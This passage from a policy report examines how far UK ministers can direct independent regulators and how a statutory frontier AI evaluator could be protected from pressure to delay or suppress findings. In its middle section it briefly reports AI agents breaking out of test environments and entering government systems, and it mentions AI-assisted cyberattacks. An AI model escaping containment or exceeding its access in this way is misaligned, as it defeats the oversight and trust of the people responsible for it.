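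Parliament narrowed this power considerably before passing the law. *The role of the state*, by Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation that campaigned on the bill, notes that the draft bill let the minister change a code so that it "reflects Government policy". The bill ministers then introduced referred to "reasons of public policy", and Carnegie UK could not tell what difference this made in practice. As the bill neared its final stages, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) objected in *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill* that ministers of any party would intrude on the regulation of speech and interfere in Ofcom's day-to-day work.

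In the final Act, the minister may change most codes only to comply with an international obligation, or for "exceptional reasons" relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. For codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse, reasons of national security or public safety need not be exceptional. The minister cannot make Ofcom include any particular measure in a code. For example, she could object that a code did too little for public safety, but could not require it to recommend a certain type of age check.

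Ofcom must still comply with a direction. The minister cannot write the code but can issue further directions until the draft is good enough. Ministers laid Ofcom's first code on illegal content in December 2024 without directing any changes. The foreign relations ground would matter more for an AI regulator than it does for Ofcom, because most frontier developers are American. A White House complaint about a draft safety code might give the minister an exceptional reason to send it back.

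### The limits compared

The four Acts combine the usual limits on direction powers in different ways.

| Body and power | Grounds | Individual cases | Written reasons | What Parliament sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | Any that relate to its functions | No directions on enforcement | Not required | The section requires nothing |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | Any that relate to its functions, or national security | Regulatory functions only in exceptional national security circumstances | Not required | The direction, or a dated note that a secret one exists |
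| Ofcom's codes | International obligations and four named subjects | Power covers codes, not cases | Required, unless security, public safety or foreign relations prevent it | The direction, or a notice that it exists and why it is secret |
| ARIA | National security | Allowed | Not required | The section requires nothing |

None of these provisions would protect an evaluator well if Parliament copied it unchanged. The Health and Safety Executive's protection covers enforcement, which an evaluator does not do. The ONR's covers regulatory functions, which may not include testing a model that a developer volunteers. Drafters would need to say expressly that no direction may concern a particular test, the content of a finding or when it is published.

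The limits on secrecy also depend on how carefully ministers follow them. The Energy Act requires ministers to report to Parliament every year on how they have used their powers over the ONR. The report for 2024–25, the UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2025), lists appointments and the documents ministers laid before Parliament, but no directions. It omits a formal notice about sensitive nuclear information that the energy minister sent in October 2024 (Hunt, 2024, *Notice to the ONR under Section 71 of the Energy Act 2013*). The omission looks like an oversight, but it means that ministers may have used a power even if the report does not mention it. Directions have a second check, because ministers must lay each one before Parliament separately or tell Parliament that a secret one exists.

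### The override that ministers dropped in 2022

The most ambitious recent proposal would have let the Treasury order financial regulators to make, amend or revoke rules. Rishi Sunak first suggested it as Chancellor in November 2021, when ministers were deciding how to replace EU financial law after Brexit. According to Alliance News' *UK ministers to get powers to overrule financial regulators, MPs told* (2022), a Treasury minister told MPs in September 2022 that the government would add the power to the Financial Services and Markets Bill, for use in "matters of significant public interest".

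Supporters of the call-in power could argue that the regulators were taking over rules that elected politicians in Brussels and Westminster used to approve, and that someone accountable to voters should make the final decision. City A.M.'s *Sunak backs down against BoE and ditches call-in power over City regulators* reports that the regulators objected that the power would weaken their ability to protect consumers and keep the financial system stable. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, warned that it could damage the regulators' reputation for independence.

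Ministers missed the deadline for adding the power at the bill's committee stage because of the change of Prime Minister that October, and they dropped it in late November. CIPP's *Government backs down from regulator override powers* (2022) quotes the City minister, Andrew Griffith, who said the bill's existing provisions were "currently sufficient". One of those provisions let the Treasury require a regulator to review a rule but left the regulator to decide whether to change it. Parliament could adapt this for an AI body by letting a minister ask it to review a testing method but not decide the outcome.

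Bloomberg's *UK scraps plan for controversial power to overrule regulators* (2022) suggests another reason for the retreat. According to its anonymous sources, ministers had seen the power as a way to make the Prudential Regulation Authority soften its position on Solvency II, the rules on how much capital insurers must hold, and needed it less once they had a deal on those rules. The regulator said only that it would faithfully implement whatever Parliament decided. If this account is right, the proposed power may have helped ministers get what they wanted even though it never became law.

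### The statement for the Electoral Commission

A statement of priorities can be as controversial as a direction if the body regulates the people who write it. The Electoral Commission oversees elections and enforces the rules on party funding, including against the party in government. The Elections Act 2022 lets ministers set out their priorities for elections in a strategy and policy statement. Both Houses must approve the statement, and the Commission must have regard to it.

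Ministers argued that this would make the Commission more accountable, and that a duty to have regard left it free to make its own decisions. In February 2022 the Commission's board told them that the statement was inconsistent with the role of an independent electoral commission. Peers voted to remove the power from the bill, but MPs put it back.

The first statement took effect in February 2024. Labour, which had opposed the power, won the general election that July, and it is unclear whether the statement is still in force.

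On paper the procedure is stricter than Ofcom's, since each House must vote in favour, but that did not answer the objection. Hazell, Boo and Pullar (2022), in *Parliament's watchdogs*, identify an "obvious tension" when the government appoints and sponsors the bodies that scrutinise it. The problem would usually be milder for a frontier AI evaluator, which would mostly examine companies. It would be acute if ministers bought a model for use across public services and the evaluator then found it unsafe. A statement of priorities that included supporting the adoption of AI in government could then be read as pressure to play down the finding.

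### Whether a formal power protects independence

Some people would respond to these disputes by giving ministers no power over an AI body. The counter-argument, as with Ofcom's statements, is that ministers would still apply pressure through letters, budgets and dismissals.

The CMA's experience supports this view. Ministers have formal powers to intervene in certain mergers, but no power to direct the CMA's general priorities. They changed its course by removing its chair and publishing a steer, neither of which required a vote in Parliament. Ministers could easily do something similar at other bodies, such as ARIA. A minister may direct ARIA only on national security grounds, but can attach conditions to its funding and remove a non-executive board member on any ground the minister considers appropriate.

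The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024) shows that the problem extends to appointments and funding. The committee reported a "worrying perception" that ministers appointed and reappointed some regulators' leaders more for their political loyalties than for their suitability. Delays in filling board seats had left some regulators struggling to reach a quorum. The committee also found that dependence on government money inevitably affected a regulator's operational independence.

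The nuclear regulator, the ONR, is the best evidence on the other side. Ministers can direct it under section 92, yet in November 2025 Starmer instead published a policy paper, the *Prime Minister's strategic steer to the nuclear sector* (UK government, 2025). He told regulators and operators to stop anything that added cost and time without clear benefit, and to avoid revisiting old decisions. If a further safety measure offered only a marginal benefit, they were to record that judgement and move on. He promised to respect regulators' independence in individual decisions, but this was still advice about how much safety is enough. He also expected regulators to have "due regard" to a framework that the government had not yet published.

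In March 2026 Reeves wrote to the nuclear regulators and industry, asking them to review their internal processes and reply within six months. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that she also promised to legislate to give the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) a secondary mandate to support growth, energy and national security. In *ONR welcomes government's response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce* (2026), the regulator said that the government's priorities would inform its work. Ministers were still using informal pressure despite the formal power to direct. A taskforce on nuclear regulation had asked for an immediate steer, so ministers may have found a steer quicker and less confrontational than a direction.

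A formal power may make informal pressure more effective, because a regulator that refuses a request knows that an order could follow. The Solvency II episode suggests how, though it involved only the threat of a power. A minister could also issue directions openly and often, as critics of the Online Safety Bill feared, and publishing them would show that the body was losing its independence but would not prevent it.

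The CMA and the ONR both received growth steers within a year, although ministers could direct only one of them. That is a reason to doubt that a direction power does much to reduce informal pressure, though the comparison is rough because the two bodies do different work and the government had different complaints about them. A direction power can still help a chief executive who wants to resist. If a minister rang the chief executive of an AI evaluator to ask her to delay publishing a finding, she could reply that she would need a published direction. If the Act barred directions about findings, she could add that he had no power to give one.

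She could say this more safely if he could not easily dismiss her or cut her budget. The Lords committee wanted select committees to be able to question any candidate to lead a regulator. It also wanted ministers to explain publicly any decision not to reappoint a regulator's leader, and to explain delays of more than three months in filling board seats. Bishop, in *House of Lords report provides clear direction for regulatory reform*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, thought the committee had accurately judged how independent regulators are but that some of its proposals needed more detail. Explaining the decision afterwards would not have saved Bokkerink's job. A fixed term with limited grounds for dismissal would offer stronger protection, though it would also make a poor chair harder to remove.

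The committee also recommended that boards be able to ask the government for guidance on political choices, because it found that ministers' guidance often read as a long list of interests and avoided the difficult trade-offs. An AI body could then publicly ask ministers, for example, how much delay to accept for a small gain in safety, instead of waiting for a private hint. Another recommendation was that more regulators raise their own income where necessary. A levy on developers would make it harder for ministers to punish an AI body by cutting its budget, but the body would then depend on money from the companies whose models it tests.

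## Who should decide what: published proposals and five test cases

Published proposals for an AI body describe its powers in detail, but most include little about its objectives or how far ministers could steer it. They also differ on who should decide how much risk from AI the country will accept. A Commons committee wants ministers to decide, the campaign group ControlAI proposed an expert board, and the chair of Parliament's human rights committee wants a regulator that sets policy itself.

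### The Commons committee's division of labour

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill. According to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), the MPs used OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They argue that this will not happen unless people trust AI, and that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems have damaged that trust.

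The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence for those decisions, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. The regulator could require developers to have their safety claims independently verified, and suspend a service already in use if nobody could control its risks. Developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models meet it.

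The report's contents list has no heading on the regulator's objectives or ministerial directions, and SCL's summary mentions neither. "Ministers must determine" could therefore mean that ministers put the limits in regulations that both Houses approve, describe them in a statement to which the regulator must have regard, or issue them as directions. Regulations would bind developers directly and give Parliament a vote, whereas a statement would let the regulator depart from the limits for good reason.

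It is also unclear whether the committee wants a statute for AISI itself. The MPs list the lack of legal powers to access models as a gap in current safeguards, and want developers of designated high-risk systems to give "independent evaluators" meaningful access. But AISI is still a division of the Cabinet Office. If it stayed there, the ministers who decided how much risk was acceptable would also control the staff who assessed the risk. A minister who wanted to approve a model could then avoid unwelcome evidence by changing what AISI studied. The committee thinks the public is entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, but that would be hard to guarantee under this arrangement.

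### One body for human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) two months earlier, on 14 September. Alex Sobel, the sponsor of the superintelligence bill, chairs the committee. The committee wants a single independent statutory body to oversee all AI, not only frontier models.

In its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, the committee would have this body monitor harms, act as a central contact for people with concerns, set codes of practice and penalise companies that break the rules. A law firm's account on Mondaq adds that the body would investigate companies and keep a public record of incidents. The committee also wants the law to prohibit some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques, and to require prior approval for high-risk systems. A second law firm's summary on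 Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, lists developing artificial superintelligence among the proposed prohibitions.

The press notice's main test is whether an AI system poses an "unacceptable risk to human rights", though it does not state an objective for the body. This test covers discrimination and invasions of privacy, which a national security objective would leave out. The committee noticed the government's shift from safety to narrower security concerns. It treats the economy only as a limit on regulation, asking that the law avoid "unjustified burdens on businesses" but not that the body promote growth.

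Sobel wants the regulator to "set policy" as well as enforce it, so the regulator would make many of the judgements that the Commons committee reserves for ministers. The committee recommends a public consultation on which uses to ban, but its press notice does not say who would decide whether other risks were unacceptable. The notice calls the new body independent without explaining who would appoint its leaders or whether ministers could direct it. It also says that AISI has no statutory power, but not whether AISI would become part of the new body.

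According to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), the Open Rights Group proposed a watchdog independent of government and industry, accountable to Parliament and able to block the deployment of AI systems. Accountability to Parliament would not necessarily prevent ministers from influencing the watchdog. The Electoral Commission is accountable to Parliament, but ministers still obtained a power to issue it a statement of their priorities.

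### The government's response so far

The government normally answers a select committee within two months. That gave it until mid-November to reply to the human rights committee, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. There was no sign of a published reply by early December, and the reply to the Commons committee is not due until January 2027. Sobel has accused ministers of lacking urgency. He argued that a wait-and-see approach to such a fast-moving industry means noticing the growing risks too late, according to *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

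Ministers' other statements suggest how they might reply. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to the planned bill on regulation and growth and described AISI as the government's means of understanding what models can do. Burnham went further on 30 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he proposed four safeguards, including requiring developers to report incidents and allowing independent experts to assess how well companies manage risks. These two match gaps that the Commons committee had identified twelve days earlier. But he offered them as principles for a "Manchester Compact" between governments, and they do not settle who in Britain would decide what risk is acceptable.

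### Lord Holmes's AI Authority and ControlAI's board

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed an AI Authority in his *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* of November 2023. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. In *AI Regulations for the UK?*, the lawyer Whittaker noted that Lord Holmes reintroduced it with the same text in March 2025. That version lapsed at the end of the session, but he was still asking ministers to put his principles into law in June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament.

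The Authority would have eleven functions, most of which involve coordinating other regulators. It would look for gaps between their responsibilities, monitor risks across the economy, accredit private auditors and help innovators "get new technologies to market", but its functions do not include testing frontier models.

The bill sets principles instead of objectives, and the Authority need only have regard to them. Under these principles, regulation should deliver safety, security, robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways for people to challenge decisions and obtain redress. Businesses should test AI thoroughly, and AI should meet the needs of older and disabled people. A final principle is that any burden should be proportionate to its benefits, taking into account "whether the burden or restriction enhances UK international competitiveness". Few safety tests would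 enhance competitiveness, at least in the short term. Because the bill does not rank the principles, the Authority could give competitiveness as much weight as it thought reasonable.

The bill would give ministers no power to direct the Authority or issue it with a statement of priorities. But they could use regulations to rewrite its functions and principles, or to abolish it, if they consulted first and both Houses approved. A minister's order to delay a report would therefore have no legal force, but a chief executive who refused would know that the minister could propose to close the Authority without a new Act.

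ControlAI proposed a much more powerful body in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a 2025 brief. AISI would become an independent regulator under the science department. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic in a training run. The law would ban certain abilities outright, including general intelligence beyond the human level and the ability to improve other AI systems. ControlAI aimed to let Britain benefit from "practical AI" while reducing the risks from superintelligence.

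ControlAI proposed an AI Security Board that would define the thresholds for licences and could order a developer to shut down a model. A group of scientists would advise it. ControlAI did not specify who would appoint or dismiss the board, or whether ministers could overrule it. Many regulators are both "independent" and "under" a department, but how independent they are depends on those details. ControlAI's later draft superintelligence bill instead gives the main powers to the Home Secretary.

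### Acceptable risk and measured risk

The Commons committee's plan depends on separating judgements about values from assessments of evidence. Elected politicians should decide how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits of AI, and AISI should supply the evidence on how dangerous a particular model is. Food law in England makes a similar division, with the Food Standards Agency assessing the risk from a new additive and ministers deciding whether to authorise it.

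This spares testers from deciding how many jobs would justify a risk to life, and stops ministers from presenting a wish to approve a model as a scientific finding. But testers cannot measure danger without making some value judgements themselves.

Evaluators who test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, for example, have to decide which people to study, because a model that teaches a trained virologist nothing may help a chemistry student a great deal. They have to choose what to compare the model with, and it will look less dangerous beside last year's models than beside a textbook. They must also decide whether to switch off the model's safeguards and how many weeks to give the participants. They cannot make these choices from facts about the model alone, because the choices depend partly on which attackers they think the country should worry about.

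Evaluators then have to decide what counts as a dangerous result. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 3 out of every 100 attempts. A developer could accurately say that it fails 97% of the time. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that they all fail is 0.97^100, or about 5%. The same test result would therefore reassure or alarm ministers depending on how many attempts the report assumed.

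Evaluators must also choose how much evidence they need before reporting a danger. If they wait until they are almost sure, they will miss some dangerous models, but if they report on weaker evidence, they will raise more false alarms and delay some safe models. This choice is a version of the trade-off between safety and benefits that the committee wants ministers to make.

Deciding what to study is also partly political, because ministers receive no evidence about a danger that nobody measures. When Kyle dropped bias from AISI's agenda, he stopped AISI from producing evidence that biased models were unacceptable, though he did not declare them acceptable.

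Ministers need technical help to set a useful limit on risk. They could announce that they would accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, but no current test can estimate such a probability for a frontier model. The testers would have to decide what the limit meant in practice, and would end up making the ministers' decision for them.

The inflation target is an example of how politicians and experts can share this work. The Treasury chooses both the price index and the target number. In December 2003 it changed the index and cut the target from 2.5% to 2%. Statisticians then calculate the index without asking ministers what the result should be. Ministers made both choices in public, before anyone knew the figures that would follow.

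An AI Act could adopt the same order of events. Ministers would describe a limit in ordinary language, for example that no model should enable someone without specialist training to make a pathogen that spreads between people. The body would propose tests and the results that would count as crossing the limit. Ministers would accept or reject the proposal before testing began, and could not change it for a model whose results they had already seen. The body could still warn about anything else it found. Some details would have to stay secret, partly because a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to pass. Testing would still involve value judgements, but ministers would have to make the important ones before they knew which company would suffer.

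There is a separate dispute over whether ministers should set the limits at all. One argument for ministers is that voters can remove them, which voters could not do to an unelected board that decided what risk the country accepts. But a board like ControlAI's would have less reason than ministers to relax a limit for the sake of an investment or an election. Parliament could also set the most important limits itself, in the Act or in regulations that need both Houses' approval.

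### Five requests from a minister

In the test cases, a hypothetical Act creates an evaluator whose only objective is to protect the public from serious harm by frontier AI. Its functions are to test models, study how people could lose control of them, and publish findings when it thinks best. A minister then makes five requests.

The table compares three powers that the Act might give the minister. The first is to publish a statement to which the body must have regard, as with Ofcom. The second is to publish general directions, but none about a particular test, model, developer or finding. The third is to give any direction, without publishing it. Whichever power the Act gives, the minister can also ask the body to do something without directing it. The body may agree if it decides for itself that the request serves its objective, but it must not let the minister make the decision.

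| The minister asks the body to | Published statement | General directions only | Unrestricted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop loss-of-control research | The body can refuse | He can probably order it | He can probably order it |
| Delay a critical report until a company announces an investment | The body should refuse | He cannot order it | He can order it, but a court might quash the order |
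| Test one country's models first | The body can refuse for good reason | He can probably order it if the country has several developers | He can order it |
| Hold back findings to keep an ally's cooperation | The body can refuse | He cannot order it, unless the Act has a national security exception | He can order it, and a court would rarely interfere |
| Examine a model within hours in an emergency | The body can agree at once, but he cannot compel it | He cannot compel it without an emergency exception | He can order it |

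A ban on directions in individual cases would not protect the loss-of-control research, because an order to stop a whole line of research is general. Whether a court would quash the order for defeating the purpose of the Act would depend on the minister's reasons. If he wanted to move the researchers to biological weapons, a judge would probably accept his decision. If his emails showed that he wanted to avoid embarrassing findings during a trade negotiation, the body would have a good case. If the minister could only publish a statement, he could omit the research or put it last, but the body could continue with it. Parliament could protect the research from any of these powers by making it a duty that no direction can remove.

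The public could read a general direction or a statement, and under Ofcom's rules the body would also have to publish its reply to the statement. If the minister gave a private direction, outsiders might not find out until researchers resigned or the subject disappeared from the body's published plans.

The request to delay a critical report is the easiest for the body to refuse, because growth is not one of its aims and a statement would take months to produce. A minister who could give only general directions might try to get round the ban on individual ones by requiring 30 days' notice of every critical report. Such a direction would name no company and might have a proper purpose, such as letting hospitals prepare, but it would also delay this report until after the announcement. A court would be more suspicious if he gave the direction just after learning of the finding. Parliament could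 avoid the problem by limiting any notice period to a few days.

Even an unrestricted power would not clearly make the delay lawful, because the minister would be using a safety Act to protect an investment. But it would help him in practice, because he could say that the results needed another check, keep the direction secret, and rely on the company making its announcement before anyone could get to court. If Parliament had made growth one of the body's aims, he could have openly given the investment as his reason.

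An informal request from the minister to delay the report would probably stay private under all three powers, because the rules on publishing directions would not cover it. An Act could change this by requiring the body to record any request from a minister about an individual finding and publish it after a fixed time.

Ministers have a better claim to decide whether the body should test one country's models first. The choice may depend on intelligence or diplomacy that the testers know little about, and it need not affect what they find. A statement of priorities would suit this decision, but the minister might not want to name the country in a document laid before Parliament. The minister could instead describe the models, for example as those whose developers share no safety information.

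A general direction would work if the country had several developers, but if it had only one, a court might treat the direction as one about that company. The minister would also need a reason connected with safety, such as the country's weak safeguards. Using the tests to put pressure on a trading partner would not qualify under this Act, though the minister might be able to justify it under a national security objective. Even if the direction were secret, people might infer it from the order in which the body published its results.

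None of these powers would make a developer hand over a closed model before release. An instruction to test American models first would have achieved little in September 2026 if American companies had refused to share them.

### Findings that might upset an ally

A request to withhold findings for an ally's sake is harder to judge than one to protect an investment, because an ally's cooperation can help keep the public safe. Events in autumn 2026 showed how much AISI depends on such cooperation, although several parts of the story remain unconfirmed.

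AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a September letter to the Commons committee that AISI did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express's report of the letter, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. De Zoete also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request. The US official said it had been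 "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early test of Astra is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless US agencies had already finished reviewing Astra.

A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, and said AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply.

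It is therefore fairly well established that the White House made the request, but not how far the companies complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but AISI had confirmed only one missing model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's stated reason was that only US organisations could use that model. De Zoete wrote his letter before the White House request became public.

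In October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini is made by Google, which Politico had not named among the companies that received the request. Narayan did not list the other models, and ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. His statement is consistent with the commentators' account that access returned after 17 days, but it does not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing everything. He did admit that Britain's position was weak, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

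None of these reports suggests that Washington asked AISI to suppress a finding. But if AISI had found a serious danger in an American model just after regaining access, a minister might well have wanted the institute to say nothing for a while.

Under a published statement, the evaluator could choose to stay quiet if it honestly concluded that losing access to future models would put the public in more danger than a delay would. It would have to consider other ways to protect people, such as warning the National Cyber Security Centre and the hospitals most at risk, or publicly describing the danger without naming the model. If it stayed quiet only to spare the minister a difficult conversation with the US government, it would be acting outside its objective.

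A ban on individual directions would prevent the minister from ordering the body to withhold this finding, unless the ban had a national security exception like the nuclear regulator's, which he could probably use. He could still give a general direction requiring the body to consult allied governments before publishing anything about their companies' models. If the direction required an ally's consent, a foreign government could veto the body's findings, and a court might well hold that this defeated the purpose of the Act. With an unrestricted power of direction, he could order the body to withhold the finding, and judges would be reluctant to question his view of relations with the United States.

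The public would probably learn less in this case than in any of the others. Freedom of information law exempts information whose release would harm relations with another state, unless the public interest favours disclosure. The Act could require the minister to tell Parliament that a secret direction existed, but there are so few frontier developers that even the date might reveal which model it concerned. A better safeguard would be to require the body to tell the Intelligence and Security Committee about every finding it withheld for an ally's sake.

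### An emergency

Suppose that AI agents are attacking hospital computers, and the minister wants the evaluator to identify the model behind them by evening. A similar attack may already have happened. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI tools, although investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

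A statement of priorities is far too slow for this, but the minister can telephone the chief executive and ask her to examine the model. The request plainly serves the body's objective, so she can agree at once. The minister would need a legal power only if she refused, perhaps because she thought another test more urgent. A power to give only general directions would not let him overrule her, because an order to examine this model would concern a particular case. An unrestricted power would, and this is the only one of the five cases in which it has a clear advantage.

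Parliament could get most of that advantage with a narrower power. The minister could order urgent work for up to seven days, but could not change, delay or suppress the results. The minister would have to publish the order within a month, leaving out any details that would still help an attacker. The minister could also give a general direction in advance requiring the body to keep a team on call at night.

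These powers would apply only to the evaluator. If the developer refused to hand over the model, the testers might be able to examine only the traces it had left on the hospitals' computers. The regulator proposed by the Commons committee could order the developer to suspend the service. Under the committee's plan, ministers decide in advance what risk is acceptable and the regulator acts when a system exceeds it, so it seems the regulator would give the order, even in an emergency.

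Ministers might also be able to act without either body, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations if existing law is not enough. These regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. But neither a regulator's order nor emergency regulations would necessarily stop a model running on computers abroad.
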